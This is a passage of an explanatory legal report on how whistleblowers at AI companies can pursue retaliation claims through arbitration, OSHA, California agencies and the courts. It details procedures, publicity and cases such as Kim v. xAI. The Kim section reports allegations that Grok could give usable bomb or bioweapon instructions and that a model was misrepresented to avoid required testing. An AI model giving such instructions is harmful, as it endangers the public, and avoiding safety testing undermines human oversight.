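Before the hearing, OpenAI's terms allow each side to depose (question under oath) three fact witnesses and any expert the other side names. Each side may also send ten written questions (interrogatories) and request documents, with no stated limit on the number of requests. The arbitrator can allow more of any of these.

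When an employer requires arbitration as a condition of a job, JAMS (2009) generally expects each side to get one deposition under its fairness standards. Those standards don't protect an employee who negotiated the arbitration terms individually, as a senior safety executive might. Courts allow more discovery. The federal rules allow ten depositions and 25 interrogatories per side by default, and California's state courts set no fixed limit on the number of witnesses a party may depose.

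Three depositions are not many when the dispute is about motive. The company says it fired the researcher for poor performance. To rebut that, she needs to know who decided to fire her and when, whether they had read her email about the virus, and how they treated people with similar reviews. She might depose her manager, the executive who approved the dismissal and the person in human resources who prepared it. That would leave none for the head of the product launch, who may have complained about her email, or for the supervisor of a colleague who had equally bad reviews and kept his job.

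The same limit hurts the company much less. Most of the witnesses work for it, so its lawyers can interview them whenever they like, and the researcher may be the only person they need to depose.

Documents may partly make up for this, since dated drafts and messages could show that the manager first criticized her work the day after she sent the email. The company also has to prove that it would have fired her anyway, so it cannot stay silent and wait for her case to fail. She can question other employees at the hearing too, though without knowing beforehand what they will say. The employment rules of JAMS (2014), since replaced by a newer edition, require a party to bring witnesses under its control if the other side asks in writing.

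Evidence held by outsiders is harder to get. In *CVS Health v. Vividus* (2017), the Ninth Circuit held that the Federal Arbitration Act does not let an arbitrator order an outsider to hand over documents before the hearing. If an outside testing firm got the same dangerous answers from the model, the researcher might not see the firm's files until the hearing.

All this material stays with the two sides, their lawyers and experts, and the arbitrator. Evidence exchanged in a lawsuit also starts out private, but it often becomes public when a lawyer attaches it to a motion, because the court puts motions in an open file. In arbitration, a motion goes only to the arbitrator and the other side.

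OpenAI's terms let either side ask the arbitrator to rule without a hearing, under the standards federal judges use, and that ruling can end the case. The American Arbitration Association's *Employment/Workplace Arbitration Rules and Mediation Procedures* (2026) are more restrictive. They let a party file such a motion only if the arbitrator is satisfied that it will probably succeed and will decide the case or narrow the dispute. OpenAI's terms therefore give the company an easier chance to win before any of its managers has to testify at a hearing.

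### Two workers, two separate cases

If the company also fired a colleague who had signed the same warning, OpenAI's terms would forbid the two workers from combining their arbitrations. Two arbitrators could hear the same managers testify about the same events and reach opposite conclusions, and neither worker could use the other's award as binding proof.

California's arbitration statute allows a court to consolidate arbitrations that arise from related events if separate arbitrators might make conflicting rulings. But this power is discretionary, and the Federal Arbitration Act generally requires courts to enforce the terms the parties agreed to, so a judge would probably keep the two cases separate.

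### The hearing and the award

The hearing resembles a trial without a jury or an audience. Witnesses testify and face cross-examination, though the arbitrator does not have to follow the formal rules of evidence. Under JAMS rules, people with a "direct interest" may attend, subject to the arbitrator's discretion, and the arbitrator may exclude anyone who is not a party. Reporters have no right to attend, and the rules give no such right to state officials who enforce SB 53.

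An arbitration hearing may have no transcript. A party who wants one has to arrange and pay for it, and JAMS's current employment rules (2021) prohibit any other recording unless the parties agree or the arbitrator directs it. If an executive explains under oath why the company released the model and nobody has hired a stenographer, the only record may be the notes people in the room took.

The arbitrator normally has 30 days after the hearing closes to issue the award, which goes to the two sides. OpenAI's terms require a written opinion that gives the factual and legal basis for the decision, but that does not guarantee much detail. JAMS asks for a concise statement of reasons with the essential findings, and an arbitrator could meet that requirement in a few pages without describing what the model did.

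### Privacy and confidentiality

Arbitration is private, meaning that outsiders cannot attend the hearing or look up the file. A worker can still be entirely free to describe the hearing afterward, because privacy does not by itself create confidentiality, a duty not to reveal what happened, though people often assume it does.

The JAMS confidentiality rule binds JAMS and the arbitrator but imposes no general duty of silence on the employee or the company. The American Arbitration Association likewise places the duty on itself and its arbitrators, unless the law, a court order or the parties' agreement provides otherwise. Some employers add a confidentiality duty by writing "confidential arbitration" into the contract.

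These OpenAI terms contain no general confidentiality clause and expressly leave workers free to disclose retaliation claims. On these terms alone, the researcher could tell a reporter that she had warned about the virus, that the company had fired her, and that an arbitrator had ruled in her favor. The company could publicize a win just as freely. The arbitrator would have to stay silent even if one of them gave a misleading account.

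Her freedom still has limits, because the arbitration agreement does not cancel any separate promise to protect company secrets, and an arbitrator can order the parties to protect sensitive information. JAMS's rule on such orders covers proprietary information, trade secrets and other sensitive material. Under the American Arbitration Association's broader rule, a single party can request an order covering "the confidentiality of the arbitration proceedings".

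The American Arbitration Association may publish awards after removing the names of the parties and witnesses. Awards that record a settlement stay private unless the parties agree otherwise. The National Law Review reported that the association would continue to release redacted summaries after its 2025 rule changes. A summary might show how an arbitrator treated a safety warning without naming the company that received it, though there are so few frontier developers that some readers could guess which one it was.

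### The data that California makes providers publish

Section 1281.96 of California's Code of Civil Procedure requires arbitration companies to publish facts about individual cases. The section refers to "consumer" arbitration, but the American Arbitration Association's *Business Advisory of Consumer Case Disclosures* tells businesses that it also applies to non-union employment disputes. Arbitration companies must update the data at least quarterly and cover the previous five years.

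The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 707* (2019) lists the fields. The table groups them and adds an invented entry for the researcher's case.

| What the provider must publish | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Whether a predispute clause led to the arbitration, and whether it named the provider | Yes to both |
| The company's name, and whether it started the case or responded | The lab's name; responded |
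| The type of dispute and, in employment cases, the worker's pay range | Employment; over $250,000 |
| Which side prevailed | Employee |
| The company's earlier arbitrations and mediations with the provider | 4 arbitrations, 1 mediation |
| Whether the worker had a lawyer, and the names of the lawyer and firm | Yes; both names |
| The dates of the demand, the arbitrator's appointment and the outcome | March 2027; June 2027; May 2028 |
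| How the case ended, and the form of any hearing | Award after an in-person hearing |
| The amount claimed, and the money, legal fees and other relief awarded | $2 million claimed; $600,000 and $250,000 in fees awarded; no other relief |
| The arbitrator's name and fee, each side's share of it, and any fee waiver | Name; $90,000; company paid 100%; no waiver |

Providers must also publish demographic data about their arbitrators as a group.

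This entry would show that a highly paid employee had beaten the lab and roughly what it had cost, but nothing in it would suggest that the case was about safety. It has no field for the worker's name, the worker's warning, retaliation, the statute, the model or the arbitrator's reasons. A sales director's discrimination claim could produce an identical entry. The best lead is the lawyer's name, since a reporter could call the lawyer and ask whether the client would talk.

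Even the outcome can be misleading, because the statute counts a party with a net monetary recovery as having prevailed. A worker who lost her retaliation claim but recovered $5,000 in unpaid expenses could appear as the winner. If the case settles, the provider has to report that, but the statute does not clearly require it to report the amount.

JAMS's *Consumer Case Information* page has a spreadsheet that names the company and gives the result. Entries can contain less information than the statute suggests. One malpractice entry in *Consumer Arbitration Disclosures* (2024), from Judicate West, another California arbitration provider, names Kaiser as the respondent and lists 433 previous cases for it, along with $9,670 in arbitration fees, all charged to Kaiser. The other party is listed as "Claimant" and the amount of the claim as "Unknown".

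Some cases may never appear in the data. The duty to publish falls on a "private arbitration company" that administers a case or is otherwise involved in it. Under OpenAI's terms, JAMS becomes involved only if the two sides cannot agree on an arbitrator. If they agree on a retired judge who works alone, probably no company has to report the case. A worker who wants even a minimal public record therefore has a reason to turn down such an arbitrator and let the case go to JAMS.

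### Taking the dispute back to court

A company that pays its arbitration fees late can lose the right to arbitrate. Under the 2019 bill, if fees remain unpaid 30 days after they are due, the worker may move the claim to court and the company must cover her resulting costs. In *Hohenshelt v. Superior Court* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that federal law does not override this rule, but it read the rule narrowly. An employer can keep the case in arbitration unless its late payment was willful, grossly negligent or fraudulent, so a rich AI company is unlikely to lose the right to arbitrate by accident.

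Disputes more often return to court after the award. A winner who needs to enforce the award asks a judge to confirm it. A loser has three months under federal law, or 100 days under California law, to ask the judge to vacate (cancel) it. A petition in a California court must attach or set out the award and any written opinion, so the arbitrator's findings enter a public file unless the judge seals them.

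Often neither side needs to go to court to confirm the award. If the company wins, there is no money to collect, and it may want confirmation only to block another claim, as Tesla did with Karl Hansen's. If the researcher wins, the company can simply pay her.

She might still ask a judge to confirm the award so that others could read it. A former IBM employee who had won an age discrimination award tried this in *Stafford v. IBM* (2023), but IBM paid in full, and the federal appeals court in New York held that there was nothing left to confirm. The court also kept the award under seal, partly because the employee had agreed to confidentiality and seemed to be using the lawsuit to escape it. An OpenAI employee would have a better argument against sealing, because these arbitration terms contain no confidentiality promise. A California state court would also not have to follow the New York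 ruling. Even so, paying quickly could help a company keep an award out of the public file.

### Why legal mistakes survive

A judge cannot vacate an arbitration award just because the arbitrator got the law wrong. The Federal Arbitration Act allows it for corruption or fraud, evident bias, serious misconduct such as refusing to hear important evidence, or a decision beyond the arbitrator's powers. In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the parties cannot add legal error to that list by contract. California has a similar rule. In *Moncharsh v. Heily & Blase* (1992), the state's Supreme Court held that an award generally stands even if a legal error is obvious from the award itself and causes substantial injustice.

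The argument for this rule is that people choose arbitration to get a quick, final answer, which full appeals would prevent. This argument is more convincing for two companies that negotiated a contract than for someone who accepted the terms by submitting a job application.

Suppose the arbitrator makes the same mistake as the trial judge in Wallen Lawson's case by requiring the researcher to prove that the company's stated reason was a pretext, and she loses. A judge could recognize the mistake and still have to leave the award in place. Lawson was able to appeal, and his appeal led to a ruling that every court in California must follow. The researcher's case would produce no such ruling, and another arbitrator could make the same mistake.

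California has a narrow exception. In *Pearson Dental Supplies v. Superior Court* (2010), an arbitrator overlooked the rule that a lawsuit pauses the deadline for demanding arbitration, and dismissed a worker's age discrimination claim as late. The California Supreme Court held that a judge could vacate the award because a clear legal error had denied the worker any hearing on the merits of a claim that employees cannot legally waive. The exception might help the researcher if an arbitrator miscounted her deadline. It would be less useful if she had a full hearing but the arbitrator applied the wrong legal test. The company could also argue that the exception does not apply at all, because OpenAI's agreement puts the arbitration under federal law.

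The parties can also agree to an appeal within arbitration. JAMS offers one if both sides consent in writing, but a company that has just won has no reason to consent. Such an appeal could correct the mistake without anyone outside the case hearing about it.

Arbitrators' mistakes are especially likely to stay hidden when they hurt workers. A researcher who loses could file the award in court with a petition to overturn it, but that would make public a finding that she was bad at her job, and the petition would very probably fail.

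The same secrecy could keep new law unsettled. Over the next few years, several arbitrators could decide who counts as a "covered employee" under SB 53, perhaps in different ways, and their decisions would not bind a court or another arbitrator. An engineer who wanted to know whether the law protected her before she sent a warning could not look up their decisions.

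## What happens before an agency and what it publishes

The Labor Department posts its judges' decisions online with the parties' names, so anyone can look up how the judges have applied a whistleblower law. A SOX retaliation claim can end in one of these decisions, and so could a claim under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which copies most of the SOX procedure. But the first stage is an investigation, and outsiders can see very little of it while it lasts.

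### The complaint and the investigation

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, investigates SOX complaints. Suppose the researcher works for a listed company, and her email about the virus also accused it of misleading investors about outside testing. Under OSHA's *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under Section 806* (2015), she can complain orally or in writing, in any language and without a particular form. She has 180 days to file, counted from the retaliation or from the day she learned of it. OSHA may excuse a late filing if she mistakenly complained to the wrong agency within that time.

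The proposed act sets a 90-day limit for this step. The National Whistleblower Center's campaign page, *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, mentions only the limit of three years or more for the later lawsuit, so the shorter limit is easy to miss.

OSHA investigates only if the researcher alleges facts that suggest each element of a retaliation claim. Close timing can be enough to suggest causation, and the company fired her three weeks after the email. OSHA stops investigating if the company proves that it would have fired her anyway.

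Some complaints end even earlier, at intake. Under a 2023 pilot, OSHA staff could close a complaint by letter if it was late, fell outside every whistleblower law the agency enforces, or described a safety problem but no retaliation. OSHA's *Policy Documents* lists a March 2026 directive on closing complaints at intake. *Whistleblower Complaint Intake Closure Procedures* (Keith, 2026) adopted it for Alaska's state program to add "triage" to complaint screening. If the directive keeps the pilot's grounds, a complaint about an email that mentioned only the virus would probably not get past intake.

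Once OSHA notifies the company of the complaint, the company has 20 days to respond in writing and ask for a meeting. Each side normally sees what the other submits. Colleagues can talk to the investigator in confidence, so the researcher may benefit from witnesses who would be afraid to testify in front of their employer. That helps her only at this stage, because a later hearing starts over.

OSHA then issues written findings on whether there is "reasonable cause" to believe the company retaliated. If OSHA finds reasonable cause, it orders back pay with interest, compensation for other losses, legal fees and, where appropriate, reinstatement.

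OSHA's most powerful remedy for a worker is a reinstatement order. Before issuing one, the agency must show the company the substance of the evidence and give it about ten business days to respond. The order takes effect when the company receives it, even if the company objects, and a judge may suspend it only in exceptional circumstances. In theory, a safety researcher could be back at work, with access to the model, long before a hearing.

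The company might refuse to obey the order. OSHA's rules say the Labor Department or the worker can ask a federal court to enforce it, but courts have not always agreed. In *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies* (2006), the federal appeals court in New York threw out an injunction that enforced such an order, although the two judges in the majority gave different reasons.

### The hearing, the appeals and the way out to court

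Either side can reject OSHA's findings and ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. The main deadlines are these:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Worker complains to OSHA | 180 days after the retaliation, or after learning of it |
| OSHA issues findings | 60 days after the complaint |
| Either side objects and requests a hearing | 30 days after receiving the findings |
| Loser asks the Administrative Review Board to review the judge's decision | 14 days after the decision |
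| Board decides whether to take the case | 30 days after the request |
| Board issues its decision | 120 days after the hearing ends, which usually means 14 days after the judge's decision |
| Loser appeals to a federal appeals court | 60 days after the final order |

If nobody objects to the findings, they become final and no court can review them.

The judge hears the evidence afresh, without a jury, and does not have to defer to OSHA's conclusions. The researcher can therefore still win after a thin investigation, but the judge cannot send the case back for a better one. As in arbitration, the formal rules of evidence do not apply, and the judge can limit how much material the two sides must exchange.

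The Administrative Review Board decides cases for the Secretary of Labor and can decline to review a judge's decision. If it accepts a case, it reconsiders the legal questions but keeps the judge's factual findings when substantial evidence supports them. The losing side still gets much more review than it would after an arbitration. If a judge mistakenly made the researcher prove pretext, the board could correct the error, and if it didn't, a federal appeals court could.

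The worker can also use her kick-out right to move the case to federal court after 180 days without a final decision, unless she caused the delay in bad faith. The court hears the case from the beginning, and either side can demand a jury. The kick-out right will nearly always become available in a contested case. If OSHA, the parties and the board each used all the time the rules allow, a case that went to the board would take 224 days, not counting the hearing.

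Only the worker has this right, so an employer that would prefer federal court can't move the case there itself. She may be able to use the right even after losing once. In *Stone v. Instrumentation Laboratory* (2009), the Fourth Circuit let a worker start again in federal court after an administrative law judge had ruled against him, because the board had not yet issued a final decision. OSHA's position is that the right ends once the department issues its final decision.

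### What outsiders can see of the investigation

OSHA does not post complaints and does not routinely post its findings. A reporter who wants them has to request them under the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law on access to government records, and the wording of the request matters.

OSHA's *Whistleblower Investigations Manual* (2022), still listed among the agency's current policies in August 2026, allows staff to "neither confirm nor deny" that an investigation exists if someone asks about a particular worker whose complaint is not already public. Staff should not give that answer to a request about a particular company, so a reporter who has heard a rumor about the researcher would do better to ask for complaints against her employer. Even then, the reporter will probably get little beyond documents that are already public while the investigation is open.

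More becomes available once OSHA closes its file, usually after it has issued findings and the time for objecting has passed, even if a judge has yet to hold a hearing. A reporter could then obtain parts of the file before the hearing begins, unless OSHA has joined the case as a party or its lawyers see a reason to withhold it. News organizations pay no search fees, and their first 100 pages are free.

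The file could include the researcher's complaint, the company's written response, witness statements and the findings. OSHA removes the researcher's name, job title and any other details that could identify her. On a safety team as small as six people, what she tested and why she was qualified to judge it could identify her, so OSHA might remove the facts an outsider would most want to know.

The company can also try to block the release of trade secrets and confidential business information. OSHA must notify the company of the request and consider its objections. If OSHA disagrees, it must give its reasons and a release date in writing. An AI company would probably argue that its test results qualify. That argument's success may depend on whether a dangerous answer from a model counts as "commercial" information, since the exemption does not cover everything a company wants to keep private.

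OSHA sometimes announces case outcomes in press releases, where it can name the company but generally names the worker only if she agrees. It also publishes totals for complaints and outcomes, and sends the Securities and Exchange Commission an unredacted copy of each SOX complaint. None of this gives the public a regular account of individual investigations.

### What becomes public at the hearing

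Under the department's rules, the public can attend a hearing unless the law allows the judge to close it. A judge who closes one must explain why the reasons for doing so outweigh the presumption of public access. The rules on sealing exhibits are similar. An AI company could reasonably ask to seal the researcher's virus prompts and the model's answers, but it would have a harder time sealing a manager's testimony about why he fired her.

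The department posts the decisions of its judges and of the board, but not the full record. Someone who wants the transcript or exhibits usually has to attend the hearing or request them. An outsider can still learn a great deal from the decision, because it must contain findings and conclusions, and judges often summarize the testimony at length. It normally names the worker as well, so OSHA's efforts to conceal her identity are of little use once a judge rules.

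If the case reaches a federal appeals court, the briefs and the opinion go into that court's public file.

### The department's review of settlements

In arbitration the two sides can settle without showing anyone the terms. They need the Labor Department's approval to settle a SOX complaint that is before the department. OSHA reviews a settlement reached during its investigation, and the judge or the board reviews one reached later. An approved settlement counts as a final order of the Secretary of Labor, and a federal court can enforce it.

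OSHA asks whether the worker agreed knowingly and voluntarily, whether she gets appropriate relief, and whether the terms are consistent with the purpose of the whistleblower law. It refuses to approve a term that would:

- stop her from giving information to the government or testifying;
- require her to warn the company before she contacts an agency;
- make her state that she has never reported anything or knows of no violation;
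- take away a whistleblower reward, such as one from the Securities and Exchange Commission.

It can also reject a penalty for breaking the agreement if the amount is far out of proportion to the harm or more than she could ever pay.

These rules protect conversations with the government, but the company can apparently still pay the researcher not to talk to anyone else. She and the company may agree to keep the settlement confidential, but their agreement doesn't bind the Labor Department. The settlement goes into a government file, and anyone can request it. The company can ask to be notified of any request and then object to the release of commercial information. If OSHA releases the settlement, it first removes the researcher's name.

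An outsider may therefore be able to read a settlement's terms, but only on request and probably without learning who signed it. The outsider may also learn little about the danger from those terms. OSHA's standard form includes an optional clause stating that the company neither admits nor denies breaking the law. Another optional clause requires the company to post a notice telling employees that it will obey the whistleblower law, which would at least alert the researcher's former colleagues.

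A company could try to avoid the review by settling privately and having the worker drop her complaint. OSHA's investigators must ask whether a withdrawal is due to a settlement. If the parties refuse to submit the agreement, OSHA may dismiss the case without factual findings, which might suit them both. But if the agency already has enough evidence that the company retaliated, it can issue findings anyway.

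When a worker settles several claims at once, OSHA approves only the terms that concern the laws it enforces. The researcher could settle her California claims in a separate agreement. She would have to submit that agreement too if it contained terms relevant to the SOX settlement, but otherwise the amount she received under it might never appear in the government's file.

### Attaullah Baig's case against Meta

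Attaullah Baig's case shows how a technical employee's warning can move from OSHA to a public court, though it is not about AI safety. Baig says he was head of security at WhatsApp, which Meta owns. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025), he wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in December 2024 to say he had reported the company to the Securities and Exchange Commission. He then told Meta he had filed a retaliation complaint with OSHA. Meta fired him in February 2025, citing poor performance.

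On September 8, 2025, Baig used the kick-out right and sued in federal court in northern California. Anyone could now read his allegations that 1,500 WhatsApp engineers had unrestricted access to user data and that account takeovers affected 100,000 users a day. WhatsApp called his claims distorted and said he had been a software engineering manager with several directors above him.

The two sides also gave different accounts of what had happened at the Labor Department. A WhatsApp spokesperson said the department had dismissed the complaint, while Baig's lawsuit said more than 180 days had passed "without a final decision". Both statements could be true, because a dismissal by OSHA is not final if the worker objects to it in time. Without the agency's file, an outsider could not easily tell whether both were true.

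Baig lost the first round in court on March 23, 2026, when Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed his case because he had not adequately alleged that he made a report protected by SOX. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026), she found that he had not shown that he reported violations of the SEC's rules on cybersecurity disclosures, and had not pleaded facts on the elements of securities or wire fraud. Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* adds that his reports did not concern internal accounting controls, another subject that SOX can cover. The Daily Journal's *Former WhatsApp cybersecurity chief's whistleblower suit dismissed* (2026) notes that part of his complaint was that Meta had broken a Federal Trade Commission privacy order. Breaking such an order is not in itself a violation that SOX lists.

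The dismissal was without prejudice, which means that Baig could try again with a better complaint. Law360 lists no later development in the case.

This is discouraging for an AI researcher who hopes to base a SOX claim on a safety warning. Baig had written to the chief executive and filed a report with the securities regulator, and the judge still wanted a clearer connection between the security failures and a violation that SOX covers. The researcher's single sentence about the annual report might not be enough. Her claim would be stronger if she had quoted the company's statement to investors and explained why it was false and why investors would care.

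The public also cannot learn from the court's ruling whether WhatsApp is secure. Beeler decided whether Baig's allegations fitted the statute, not whether they were true, and there has not yet been a trial.

### Could the Constitution end these hearings?

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6-3 that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for fraud through its own judges. The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "suits at common law", and the Court held that these include a claim for penalties that resembles a traditional fraud claim. An exception lets Congress assign cases about certain "public rights" to agencies, but the Court found that it did not apply.

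Employers can make a similar argument about whistleblower hearings. The dispute is between two private parties, and the worker may seek money for emotional distress or damage to her reputation, much as someone might in an ordinary lawsuit. The worker can get a jury by taking the case to federal court, but the employer cannot insist on one.

The Labor Department's best precedent is *NLRB v. Jones & Laughlin Steel* (1937), in which the Supreme Court let an agency order reinstatement and back pay for workers fired over union activity. The Court reasoned that Congress had created a new right, with remedies unknown to the common law. *Jarkesy* did not overrule that decision. An order reinstating a SOX whistleblower with back pay looks much like the one the Court upheld in 1937, but large damages for emotional distress are harder to defend.

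The AI Whistleblower Protection Act might be more vulnerable than SOX to a challenge under *Jarkesy*. The Senate text would let the Labor Department award double back pay. The Court in *Jarkesy* distinguished money that restores a victim's position from money that punishes a wrongdoer, and an employer would argue that the second half of the award is punishment. Congress could reduce the risk by letting only courts double the pay.

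The Third Circuit applied *Jarkesy* to the Labor Department in *Sun Valley Orchards v. Department of Labor* (2025). The department had ordered a New Jersey farm to pay more than half a million dollars in penalties and back wages over its treatment of foreign seasonal workers. The appeals court held that the farm was entitled to have a federal court decide the case. The ruling is awkward for the department because the order included back wages as well as penalties, though the case did not involve a whistleblower.

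Employers can also challenge agency hearings on the ground that the judges are too hard to fire. Administrative law judges can be fired only for good cause, as found by a separate board whose members have also had protection from removal. In February 2025 the Justice Department said it would no longer defend this arrangement. In August 2025 the Fifth Circuit, in *Space Exploration Technologies v. NLRB*, upheld orders halting labor board cases against SpaceX and two other companies, partly because the protection for the labor board's judges was probably unconstitutional. The Labor Department's judges have the same protection, so an employer in Texas, Louisiana or Mississippi could ask a court to stop a whistleblower hearing for the same reason.

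A company that won either argument might regret it, because it could face a lawsuit that anyone could follow instead of a hearing that few people knew about. OSHA could still investigate, and 180 days after her complaint the researcher could take the SOX claim to a federal court with a jury. Workers who had relied on the cheaper hearing and cannot afford a federal lawsuit would have the most to lose.

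### The California Labor Commissioner

The Labor Department cannot hear the researcher's claims under sections 1102.5 and 1107.1. The nearest equivalent for those claims is the California Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's labor laws.

The commissioner's staff investigate and may hold a hearing to gather evidence. During the investigation, the commissioner can ask a judge for a temporary order putting the worker back in her job. If the staff find retaliation, the commissioner can direct the company to rehire the worker, pay her lost wages with interest and cover her legal fees. If the company refuses, the commissioner can sue. Since 2018 the commissioner has also been able to issue a citation, which the company can contest at a hearing and then in court.

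An arbitration agreement should not stop most of this under the reasoning of *EEOC v. Waffle House*. A California appeals court took the same view in *In re Uber Technologies Wage and Hour Cases* (2023). It let the commissioner and the state attorney general sue Uber and Lyft for penalties and for money for the drivers, even though the drivers had agreed to arbitrate. A citation for retaliation fits the same reasoning because it is the state's case against the company.

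This route is weak because the researcher does not control it. If the commissioner dismisses her complaint, she can bring her own lawsuit, but OpenAI's terms let the company send it to arbitration. She therefore depends on a busy office. In May 2024 the California State Auditor reported that the commissioner had about 47,000 unresolved wage claims in mid-2023 and too few staff to handle them. Retaliation complaints go to a different unit, so the figure is only a rough sign of how stretched the office was.

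The commissioner publishes less about individual cases than the Labor Department's judges do. The office reports the number of retaliation complaints to the legislature each year and announces some of the larger citations in press releases, but it has no online collection of decisions like the federal one. A reporter can request records under the California Public Records Act, though the law generally keeps witnesses' identities confidential. If the commissioner sues, the complaint becomes public at once, and it carries more weight than a worker's own complaint because a state investigator has already reviewed the evidence and believed the worker.

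## What happens in court and before a jury

Anyone can read Devin Kim's account of how xAI fired him, because he included it in a complaint filed in a public court. Most lawsuits end before a jury hears them, and Kim's may too. The table shows what the public can usually read if a case goes through trial.

| Stage | What happens | What a stranger can usually read |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The worker sues | All of the worker's allegations |
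| First response | The company denies the claims, asks the judge to dismiss them, or asks for arbitration | The company's legal arguments, but often few facts |
| Discovery | The two sides exchange documents and question witnesses | Almost nothing |
| Summary judgment | One side, usually the company, asks the judge to rule without a trial | The evidence attached to the papers, except what the judge seals |
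| Trial | Witnesses testify before a jury | Nearly all the testimony and exhibits |
| Verdict | The jury answers a list of questions | The answers and any damages |
| Appeal | A higher court looks for legal errors | The briefs, the opinion and most of the record |

### What Kim alleges

*Kim v. X.AI Corp.* is case 26CV495445 in Santa Clara County. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint* (2026), which Kim's lawyers filed on June 9, makes five claims:

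- retaliation under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute;
- retaliation under section 98.6, which protects workers who use their rights under the Labor Code;
- wrongful discharge in violation of public policy;
- unfair competition;
- breach of the covenant of good faith and fair dealing, because xAI allegedly fired him partly to stop his stock from vesting.

Kim demands a jury trial on every issue a jury can decide. A judge would decide the unfair competition claim, since the California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly v. Superior Court* (2020) that there is no right to a jury on such claims. Kim seeks lost pay, damages for emotional distress, punitive damages and legal fees, but names no total.

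The following account is Kim's, and no court has tested it. California law generally protects statements in a complaint from defamation suits, so a plaintiff can make strong accusations at little risk.

Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees, and built software for collecting training data and evaluating models. He says that in January 2025 he warned Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, and Jimmy Ba, a co-founder and Kim's supervisor, that Grok could give people usable instructions for making bombs or biological weapons. In July he proposed stronger tests for biological risk and training that would make Grok refuse dangerous questions. He alleges that Ba called AI safety "useless" and was unconcerned when Kim suggested that Grok might help someone develop anthrax.

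Kim gives no test results in the complaint to support the warning about biological weapons, so an outsider cannot tell what anyone asked Grok, how it answered, or whether a biologist would have found the answer useful. Kim says he helped collect data on catastrophic risks after moving full-time to the safety team in July 2025, so xAI may have test results.

Kim also alleges that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a model called Grok Code 1 to avoid testing that European Union law required, and that Elon Musk had to intervene. The complaint doesn't identify the test or the person Ba misled, and it doesn't say that Kim reported the episode. Reporting it might not have helped him, because section 1102.5 covers violations of federal, state and local law, not European law. The allegation helps him mainly as evidence of Ba's attitude to safety.

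The account of the firing is much more detailed. On Friday, September 12, 2025, Kim updated Musk on a project about bias in Grok and planned to present the work to xAI's leaders the following week. On Monday evening, September 15, Ba took Kim to an interview room and said the project was "not working out". Kim phoned Hendrycks, who said there was no basis for firing him. Ba had Kim end the call and told him he was fired. Someone from human resources took Kim's laptop and walked him out. Kim says Hendrycks called him later that night and said Ba had repeatedly changed his explanation.

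Kim says that in August he sent xAI's legal department a written report on racial discrimination by Grok. If so, his firing falls within the 90 days in which California presumes retaliation. But the presumption helps him only if at least one of his warnings was a protected disclosure, and xAI has good arguments that none was.

For the weapons warnings, Kim cites 18 U.S.C. § 842(p)(2)(B), which makes it a federal crime to teach someone to make an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction while knowing that the person intends to use it for a violent crime. xAI could reply that it did not know of any user with such an intention. For the discrimination report, he cites a California law under which "no individual or group should be discriminated against" in the use of AI. That passage reads like a statement of policy, and xAI could argue that a company cannot violate it.

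Kim's best argument may rest on consumer protection law. He says he believed xAI was misrepresenting Grok to customers as safe and unbiased. The laws against misleading customers plainly apply to xAI, and Kim needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking them. He would still have to show that his warnings disclosed facts suggesting such a violation and did not just ask for a safer product.

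### xAI's response so far

xAI and its owner, SpaceX, did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal. Kim sued both companies three days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) also covered the case that week, so his allegations quickly reached people who would never look at a court file.

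In October, Kim repeated some of his allegations at a New York City Council hearing on AI safety. CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (2026) reported that SpaceX testified there after missing an earlier hearing and receiving a subpoena. Kang's *xAI Safety* (2026) quotes a SpaceX government relations manager's reply when asked about Kim's firing: "I do not know about that incident." The council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters that she believed the manager was lying. The manager may have been telling the truth, since someone in government relations would not necessarily know why an engineer in another part of the group was fired.

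In the lawsuit, Kim's lawyers can require xAI to choose the people most qualified to testify about the firing, and those witnesses must cover what the company knows or can reasonably find out. The lawyers may also get to question Musk. California courts usually protect top executives from depositions unless they have unique knowledge of the dispute, but Kim says he met Musk three days before the firing and messaged him the night he was fired to ask for his job back.

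A company normally has 30 days after it receives a complaint to respond, though the two sides can agree to extend that deadline. By early December 2026, no news report had mentioned an answer from xAI, a motion to send the case to arbitration, or a trial date. Any of these would appear on the court's docket under the case number.

A company's answer to a complaint might reveal very little. Kim did not swear to the complaint, so California's rules let xAI deny all of it in one sentence and then list its defenses. In federal court, a company has to respond to each allegation and may also give its own account of events. OpenAI (2025), for example, included counterclaims against Musk and xAI in its answer to Musk's lawsuit.

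To win a motion to compel arbitration, xAI would have to show the judge its agreement with Kim, and outsiders could then read terms that are now unknown. There is some evidence that xAI has such agreements with at least some of its staff. In October 2025, OpenAI's answer to a separate lawsuit by xAI mentioned an arbitration demand from a former xAI finance employee who alleged unlawful activity. Without that filing, outsiders might not have known about the claim.

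### Gruendel's case against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, made similar allegations in a lawsuit he filed in federal court in northern California on November 21, 2025. He accuses the company of dismissing several of his safety concerns because it wanted to sell a robot quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

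Ngo (2025) reported in *Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI's robot could fracture* that Figure fired Gruendel in September, days after he made a safety complaint to the chief executive and chief engineer. Gruendel says he told executives that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull and that one had already gashed a refrigerator door. He also alleges that Figure "gutted" its safety plan after raising money.

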